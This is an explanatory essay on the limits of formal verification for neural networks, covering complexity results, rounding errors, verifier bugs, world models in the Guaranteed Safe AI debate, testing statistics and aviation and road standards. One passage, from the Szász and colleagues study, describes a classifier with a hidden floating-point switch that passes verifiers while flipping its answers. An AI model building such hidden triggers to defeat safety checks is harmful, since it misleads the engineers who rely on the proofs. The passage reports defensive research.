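NP-completeness describes the hardest cases. A method that decided every query quickly would prove that P = NP. *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, 2026) described the P versus NP question as unsolved on 28 November 2026, although *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported rumours of unpublished breakthroughs.

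The result concerns the worst case, and a typical query may be easier. In the networks from the 3-SAT translation, every ReLU that enforces a 0 or 1 can be on or off. In a trained network, many ReLUs stay on or stay off throughout the input set, so the verifier can treat them as linear. This helps explain why α,β-CROWN can verify the ACAS Xu networks in seconds. Sälzer and Lange's argument also shows that if the number of ReLUs is fixed, the running time grows only moderately with the size of the rest of the network. But the number of cases rises from about a million with 20 undecided ReLUs to about 10¹⁸ with 60, so a slightly larger input set can leave too many ReLUs undecided for a proof to be feasible.

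One of the competition's benchmarks makes use of this. According to Ladner and colleagues, a program called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. For example, if a node's value z always lies between 1 and 3, its ReLU is always on. A network could compute the same value as

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

which has two undecided ReLUs. The difficulty therefore depends on how a network represents a function as well as on the function itself.

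Training can reduce the number of undecided ReLUs but doesn't remove the hard cases. α,β-CROWN timed out on 5% of queries about Kaulen's six image classifiers. Kaulen selected 60 of these queries for the 2026 competition, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, more than any other tool.

The hardness of verification does not rule out fast methods that sometimes answer "unknown", such as interval propagation. But unless P = NP, every fast and sound method fails to prove some true properties.

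A counterexample is short and easy to check, but nobody knows a way to give equally short evidence that none exists. A proof that none exists may have to list a very large number of cases, which makes it harder to check.

### Queries that no algorithm may be able to settle

Some networks use smooth activation functions such as tanh or the sigmoid, eˣ/(eˣ + 1). In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) asked whether any algorithm can decide every query about such networks, and proved that this question is equivalent to one the logician Alfred Tarski raised about the real numbers. Tarski had found an algorithm that decides every statement built from addition, multiplication and comparison. He asked whether one also exists when statements may contain the exponential function. As of 2023, that question had been open since the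 1950s.

Their theorem assumes rational weights, exact arithmetic and specifications made of linear inequalities. It covers networks that may combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic version of ReLU, so networks with only sigmoids could be easier to verify.

The open question has little effect on engineering. If the input set is bounded and the requirement holds with some margin, however small, a verifier that splits the set into ever smaller pieces will eventually prove it. If some input clearly breaks the requirement, a fine enough search will find one. The verifier may run forever only if the output exactly touches the limit without crossing it. Accepting a small error avoids this, although Isac and colleagues note that the approximate problem is still NP-complete.

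A recurrent network feeds its hidden values back into itself at the next step, which gives it a memory. Siegelmann and Sontag showed in the 1990s that such a network can simulate any computer program. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever stops, so none can decide for every recurrent network whether it ever produces a given output. The same limit applies to closed loops, because a loop whose plant adopts the controller's action as its next state is a recurrent network. No algorithm can decide for every closed loop whether it stays safe forever, but a barrier function can prove that a particular loop does.

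This result requires unlimited time and numbers with unlimited digits. If the run has a fixed length, the verifier can treat the recurrent network as an ordinary one with a copy of its layers for each step, which means 238 copies for the braking car. If the numbers have a fixed number of digits, the network has only finitely many internal states, and a program could in principle check them all.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange proved a similar limit for transformers. No algorithm can decide for every transformer encoder whether some input, of any length, produces a given output. They assume exact arithmetic. With numbers of fixed size, the problem becomes decidable but can still be extremely hard. The limit does not apply to a vision transformer that divides every image into the same number of patches, because its inputs have a fixed length.

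### The convex relaxation barrier

Another limit affects the fast methods that replace each ReLU by linear bounds. The triangle around an undecided ReLU is the smallest convex set that contains its graph, but it can still be too large. A network can compute the larger of two numbers as

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), for a and b between 0 and 1.

The true maximum is 1. The input to the ReLU ranges from −1 to 1, so the triangle's upper line is (a − b + 1)/2. Replacing the ReLU with this line gives an upper bound of (a + b + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 when a and b are both 1. At that point the ReLU's true output is 0, but the triangle allows 0.5. Optimising the slopes cannot lower this bound, because only the lower line's slope is adjustable.

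If a method encloses each ReLU separately, using only that ReLU's input and output, its bounds can't be tighter than those of a linear programme that uses the triangle relaxation for every ReLU. Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier in 2019. In their experiments, even the best bounds possible within this limit were often far from the true values. Baader and colleagues later showed that redesigning the network does not solve the problem, because no ReLU network can compute the maximum of two numbers in a way that makes the triangle bounds exact for every range of inputs.

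Methods that use more information can pass the barrier. Since a is at most 1, the ReLU's output in the example is at most 1 − b. Adding this constraint lowers the bound to b + 1 − b = 1, which is exact. α,β-CROWN's cutting planes serve the same purpose. Branch and bound also works, because the final output is a when a is larger and b when b is larger. Both remedies take more computation.

### How a verified network can still err

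Most verifiers treat a network as a calculation with real numbers. The computer in a car uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and it rounds after every operation. In single precision, the format most networks use, the result can depend on the order of the additions:

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1.

The first sum loses the 1 because single precision has no number between 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2. In double precision, both sums give 1. A graphics processor divides long sums among many parallel units, so the order of addition depends on the hardware, the software library and how many images it processes together. The order can also change between runs.

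A proof that assumes exact arithmetic can be correct while the running network gives the wrong label, if the right class wins by less than the network's rounding error. The verifier also rounds its own calculations. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that neglecting these errors leads to false proofs in practice. They found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's claims of robustness for a trained network, and constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gives wrong results.

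Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as it runs. To show the difference, they hid a switch in a classifier of handwritten digits. The switch is a sum whose computed value depends on the precision or order of the additions, and it can change all the network's answers. They ran the order-dependent versions in eight environments, combining two software libraries, two kinds of processor, and batches of 1 or 10 images. One network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in some environments and 0.11% in others. With one library on a graphics processor, changing the batch from 1 image to 10 was enough to cause this difference.

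They then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten detected the easiest of the order-dependent switches but missed the hardest one and the switch that depends on precision. The hardest switch did not activate in any of the eight environments, but a practically sound verifier should still have allowed for it. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because the proof would still cover a different calculation from the one the car performs.

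An attacker has to build such a network on purpose, so these results do not show that ordinary networks fail this way. For an ordinary network, engineers can leave a margin for rounding. A standard result in numerical analysis limits the rounding error of a sum, whatever the order, to about

n × u × S,

where n is the number of terms, S is the sum of their absolute values, and u is 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision. For 1,000 terms with S = 100, the error is at most 0.006. For the sum with 2²⁴ above, the limit is about 6, which would reveal that the computed result is unreliable.

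A verifier that widened the bounds of every node by this amount would cover all orders of addition. The resulting bounds would be looser, especially in deep networks, and the formula does not cover libraries that replace the sums with a different calculation. Finding the exact worst order is much harder, and Szász and colleagues suspect that this problem is itself NP-hard.

Rounding also makes disputes between verifiers hard to settle. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a tiny amount, so one tool's proof and another's counterexample could both count as correct. In 2026, the organisers required the input to meet the specification exactly. A counterexample whose output broke the requirement only when they allowed an error of 0.0001 still earned the tool its points, but did not count against another tool's proof. The organisers ran every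 counterexample with the same software version on an ordinary processor, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases could come out differently elsewhere.

### Faults in the verifiers themselves

A verifier is also a large program that can contain ordinary bugs. A false counterexample is easy to expose, but a false proof can go unnoticed if nobody finds an input that contradicts it. In the 2023 competition, Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, reported proofs for every problem in the vision transformer benchmark. No other tool had a counterexample, and the proofs were found to be unsound only later.

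In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built test problems with known counterexamples that are hard to find, so any proof that a network makes no error on one of these problems must be wrong. They trained small networks to misclassify certain chosen inputs by a narrow margin and to withstand attacks everywhere else. They kept only those counterexamples that strong search programs failed to find, including one that made 1,000 attempts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks.

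| Verifier | Version or method | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Splitting on activations | 10 of 206 |
| α,β-CROWN | Splitting on inputs | 7 of 206 |
| NeuralSAT | Splitting on activations | 10 of 206 |
| NeuralSAT | Splitting on inputs | 4 of 206 |
| Marabou | 2023 | 29 of 206 |
| Marabou | 2024 | 0 of 186 |
| PyRAT | 2024 | 0 of 186 |

The false proofs from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause. Both tools used the auto_LiRPA library to compute bounds, and it mishandled average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of an image with its average. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, and gave wrong bounds without a warning when it didn't. The developers have since fixed the fault. Before that, an engineer who ran both tools as a cross-check could have got the same false proof twice. Marabou's developers suspect that its errors come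 from its interaction with a commercial solver, but Zhou and colleagues report that the exact cause is unknown.

A verifier that passes this test may still be unsound. PyRAT produced no false proofs, but it also proved only 25% of the ordinary problems for one network design and 12.5% for another, so it had fewer opportunities to make a mistake than a tool that reaches more verdicts.

The competition now includes SoundnessBench and a benchmark that uses the 3-SAT translation. Edoardo Manino designed the second by generating 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable formulas and encoding them as ReLU networks, so the correct verdicts are known in advance. In another check, ACT's developers run the network on sample inputs and test whether every node's value lies within the computed bounds. This can catch a faulty layer even when the final verdict happens to be right.

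In the main track of the 2026 competition, the organisers counted 94 results from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, so not all of these were false proofs. They counted none from Vibecheck, a verifier built with an AI coding tool, although it reported 1,947 proofs.

### Sound rounding and proofs that others can check

The simplest protection against rounding errors in the verifier is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the computed range always contains the exact value. Kaulen and colleagues list floating-point soundness among PyRAT's features. Rounding the bounds outward protects a proof about the network in exact arithmetic. To cover the network as it runs on the car's computer as well, the verifier must either follow that computer's precision and order of operations or allow for every possible order.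 Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as scaled integers. Integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as the total stays within the permitted range.

To protect against bugs, a verifier can produce a certificate that a separate program checks. In the earlier example, the network is y = ReLU(x) − x/2 and y must stay above −0.1, so a violation would require y ≤ −0.1. With the ReLU on, y = x/2 and x ≥ 0. Multiplying the inequality by ½ gives y ≥ 0, which rules out a violation. With the ReLU off, y = −x/2 and x ≤ 0, and multiplying by −½ again gives y ≥ 0. The certificate lists the two cases and the multiplier for each. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The checker only has to multiply, add and confirm that the cases cover every possibility, so it can be much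 simpler than the verifier.

Isac, Barrett, Zhang and Katz added proof certificates to Marabou in 2022. They reported that on ACAS Xu, Marabou almost always produced a certificate, with little extra running time. Checking a certificate also takes time, and a proof with a million cases needs a certificate with a million parts.

The checker can also contain errors. Marabou's first checker was a C++ program that used floating-point numbers. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a replacement called Imarabou, written in a language with a built-in theorem prover. Imarabou calculates exactly, and its developers have used the prover to verify its core, but not yet the whole program. The added reliability makes checking slower. An earlier paper on the project, *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), notes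 that more reliable checkers usually scale less well, and offers several checking modes that balance reliability and scalability differently.

The competition doesn't yet require certificates, and Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a longer-term goal. A checker would have caught the false proofs only if it recalculated auto_LiRPA's bounds for the pooling layers from the network itself instead of accepting them as given. Even a certificate that passes every check applies only to the network in exact arithmetic, so engineers still need a margin for rounding on the car's own hardware.

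## From a proved model to a physical system

Suppose a verifier proves that the braking car never hits the obstacle, a separate program checks the proof, and the engineers leave a margin for rounding errors on the car's computer. The result still depends on three assumptions. The equations of motion and the camera model must include everything the real car and camera can do. The specification must capture what people want from the car. The network, software and hardware on the road must be the ones the verifier analysed. These are claims about the world, so engineers have to support them with measurements and inspections.

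### Behaviour outside the model

In the benchmark, full braking always slows the car at 7.93 m/s², so it stops from 20 m/s in about 25 metres. On packed snow, a real car may slow at only 2 m/s² and need 100 metres, and the proof does not cover that road. A proof for a model that allowed any deceleration from 2 to 8 m/s² would cover it, but the car would then have to start braking 100 metres before every obstacle, even on dry asphalt, unless it could measure the road surface.

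Assumptions about other people can fail too. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and the software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. The Board named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause. Even a correct proof that the car avoids every pedestrian on a marked crosswalk would not have covered this case.

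Camera models are harder to check than equations of motion. Estornell and colleagues warn that a learned generator may leave out images the camera could take. Counterexamples are easier to check than proofs, because engineers can try them on the real system. Akinwande and colleagues cite work in which failures found in a world model also occurred in reality.

### Requirements that leave something out

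In February 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because their driver-assistance software could roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles an hour (9 km/h). Tesla had designed it to do this at junctions where the car detected no other road users moving nearby. A verifier could have proved that the cars met this specification, but they would still have broken the law, which requires a full stop.

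The same month, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began investigating about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints of unexpected braking, often at motorway speeds. A specification that only forbids collisions permits such braking. To rule it out, engineers would also have to prove that the perception network recognises a clear road.

### Software that runs differently on the road

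An earlier Tesla recall, of 11,704 cars in autumn 2021, also concerned unexpected braking. Tesla traced the braking to a software update that could interrupt communication between two chips in the car's computer. The video networks on one chip then ran less consistently than expected and produced wrong velocity estimates for other vehicles, which caused false collision warnings and automatic braking. A proof about the networks' weights would not have covered this fault, because the error was in how the computer ran the networks.

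Small differences arise even without a fault. In the 2025 verification competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that some tools reported different outputs from those the organisers' standard software produced for the same network. The organisers discarded the reported outputs and recalculated them.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson asks how someone who receives a proof can know that it describes the machine in front of them, and that the machine has no manufacturing defects or hidden changes. In *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication. For example, a car could run a network only if the network's digital fingerprint matches the one in the certificate. This check would detect a changed weight but not a faulty chip, and Ammann agrees that users must also be able to trust the hardware.

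### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Dickson and Ammann were debating a proposal that applies to much more than cars. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that developers of sufficiently risky AI systems should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees. Ammann is one of the paper's 17 authors, as is Clark Barrett, who also worked on Reluplex and the braking benchmark. The proposed approach combines a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, with a safety specification and a verifier. The braking benchmark has the same structure on a small scale, and its world model consists of the equations of motion and the perception surrogate.

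The guarantee may be a proof that the system never violates the specification, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges to such a bound with more computation. The verifier can check the AI system's outputs instead of its weights, so the system doesn't have to be small or interpretable.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A simulator trained as a black box is at level 1, and an image generator such as a GAN belongs at roughly the same level. Level 3 requires human experts to audit the whole model, and level 4 requires a proof that the model correctly simplifies the laws of physics. Level 5 has no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

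They rank specifications in a similar way. Level 3 covers hand-written rules for limited properties, such as those for the braking car. Level 4 combines logic with neural networks for concepts that are hard to define, like the earlier specification that used a second network to recognise stop signs. A level 7 specification would contain everything people might want in every context.

### Can a world model be good enough?

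Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and no such system fully describes the physical world. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to check the onboard software for internal faults, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes around 20% of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%. He also points out that no self-driving car comes with a proof that it will not crash, despite the money developers have invested.

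Ammann replies that a world model does not have to be exact as long as it includes everything that could happen, as an over-approximation does. For example, a model can be used to guarantee that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people the same way, with a set of possible behaviours instead of a single prediction, so that the proof covers every behaviour in the set.

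The cost of this approach becomes clear on a city street. Suppose a pedestrian stands 2 metres from the car's path and may run into it at any moment at 3 m/s, which takes 0.67 seconds. If the car is close enough, its front passes before the pedestrian arrives. If it is far enough away, it can stop. There is no dangerous distance in between only if

v²/(2a) ≤ v × 0.67, and so v ≤ 2a × 0.67.

With a = 7.93 m/s², this limits the car to 10.6 m/s, or 38 km/h, even if it reacts instantly. If the pedestrian stands 1 metre from the path, the limit is 19 km/h. Human drivers go faster because they assume that most pedestrians will stay on the pavement, but a proof that relied on the same assumption would not cover a pedestrian who runs out.

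A similar exchange concerns machines that synthesise DNA. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating a human body for years, whereas one of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell. Ammann answers that it would be enough to show that none of the virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell. This test would not require predicting the course of an illness, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies and require biologists to know every way a virus can enter a cell.

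Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops a widely used software-testing library, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only shifts the developer's task from showing that the system is safe to showing that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time studying possible failures directly. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. In the braking example, anyone can read the figure of 7.93 m/s² and ask whether it holds on snow, while such an assumption is much harder to find in a collection of test drives on dry roads.

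Proponents also reject the idea that they promise perfect safety. Martinez Suñe, replying to Dickson, points out that the specification can itself contain probabilities, so the approach does not depend on a failure rate of zero. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for doubts about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a property that the verifier has proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

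(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With an ε of one in a thousand, the guarantee over the braking car's 238 steps is only 79%. Raising it to 99.9% requires a model that is wrong in no more than about one step in 240,000.

As a further defence, Ammann suggests a monitor that compares observations with the model and switches to a fallback when they disagree. In a comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. A monitor can still be useful when a proof depends on a model, because it can check that model. But it may detect a mismatch too late. On snow, the monitor may not detect that the car's brakes deliver only 2 m/s² until the car brakes hard. If the car does so 25.7 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s, it still hits the obstacle at about 17 m/s.

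Ammann considers the approach best suited to fields with a solid scientific basis, such as the control of power grids, and less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. Driving involves both, because physics describes a car's braking well, but nobody has an equally reliable model of the pedestrians around it.

### Cheaper proofs and the same assumptions

AI systems can now write large computer-checked proofs, which makes proving much less work. They can also help engineers write models, but checking a proof does not establish whether a braking coefficient is right for a particular road. Dickson expected AI to help more with proving than with modelling and specification.

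The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the main programme to grow out of the proposal, Safeguarded AI, which has changed course because of this progress. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that it dropped plans to develop specialised AI for the work because general models were improving faster than expected. The programme also extended the scope of its tools from the control of physical systems to areas such as software and hardware verification. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, which avoids most of the difficulty of modelling the physical world.

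Ammann has since become the programme's director. In the programme's May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that as proving scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people need better tools to examine these. Ammann also considers it less likely that countries will agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind such a verifier. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

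*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn their own world model by interacting with their surroundings. The model would be suitable for formal analysis, and the agents would correct it when it turns out to be wrong. The paper cites earlier work on how to learn models whose error can be measured. For a car, however, a measured error applies only to conditions similar to those in which it was measured.

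### How many hours of testing would be enough?

Testing the finished car avoids the need for a world model, but it takes a very long time to show that failures are rare. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without a failure is

e^(−λn).

If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. After n hours without a failure, an engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n.

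The usual limit for catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems is one per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing takes three billion hours without a failure, or 34 years for 10,000 aircraft flying day and night. A single failure raises that to about 4.7 billion hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in 1993 that testing could not establish such low failure rates for software.

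Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, and conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. That conclusion is too strong, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of driving that far without failing. For 95% confidence, the car would have to drive three million miles without a failure. They add that even a long test can become outdated, for instance if other drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars.

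How much testing redundancy avoids depends on whether the systems fail independently. Suppose a camera system and a radar system each fail to detect an obstacle in one hour out of 32,000. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, and testing each system for about 95,000 hours would be enough. But if 1% of the camera's failures coincide with a radar failure, both fail about once in 3.2 million hours, more than 300 times as often. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to combining several versions of a program, since nobody can show that the versions fail independently without testing them together for just as long.

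The same calculation applies to a proved system if the only evidence for its model is that the model has not been wrong so far. Showing that reality departs from the model less than once in a billion hours would again take three billion hours. A model helps because engineers can test its parts separately and under the worst conditions. For example, they can measure braking on ice in an afternoon, without waiting for ice in ordinary traffic, and then leave a margin for error.

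### What aviation authorities accept

Aviation authorities already accept proofs about conventional software. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main standard for aircraft software, allows formal analysis to replace some tests if the applicant justifies the method's soundness and its assumptions. However, the main standard expects engineers to derive software from detailed requirements, whereas a neural network learns its behaviour from data.

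The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules for such systems. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes the evidence it expects. Applicants must define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, test the system's robustness, and monitor it in service. They must also control its configuration, which helps ensure that the software in the aircraft is the version they assessed. The amount of evidence depends on the risk. The paper does not require formal proof, but proofs could support the evidence of robustness.

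In a 2023 project called ForMuLA, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to a neural network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft part. They checked whether small changes in the input could change the estimate too much, and whether the estimate moves in the right direction when the input changes.

EASA also has a rule that an AI tool that organisations use in safety work may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently checks its output. By the same reasoning, an AI system that writes proofs might not need approval if a separate, trustworthy program checks every proof.

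None of EASA's AI-specific requirements are final yet. In November 2025, it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and a second proposal was due in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's September 2026 overview lists only the first proposal. In June 2026, EASA opened a ten-week consultation on new guidance that extends to more autonomous systems and to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. An aircraft that taxis without a pilot's supervision would be one of these more autonomous systems.

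The industry standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, is also unfinished. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on this guidance since 2019. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting material and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

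Manufacturers also have to deal with regulatory differences between countries. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and Collins Aerospace, compare EASA's framework with the US Federal Aviation Administration's. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year US project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

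### Standards for road vehicles

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It builds on two older standards. ISO 26262 deals with faults in electronics and software, such as the broken communication between Tesla's chips. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when a fault-free system isn't good enough for the situation, such as when a network misreads a pedestrian in the dark.

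Developers following ISO/PAS 8800 prepare an assurance argument, a structured case that links each safety claim to evidence. Formal proofs can be part of that evidence, alongside test results, analysis of the training data and monitoring on the road. A PAS (publicly available specification) requires less agreement among ISO's members than a full international standard. ISO normally reviews it after three years, which for ISO/PAS 8800 would be around the end of 2027.

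ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess a neural network's robustness. A developer could use it to support one claim in the argument, such as that a sign classifier tolerates changes in brightness within a given range. The developer would still need road data to show that real changes stay within that range.
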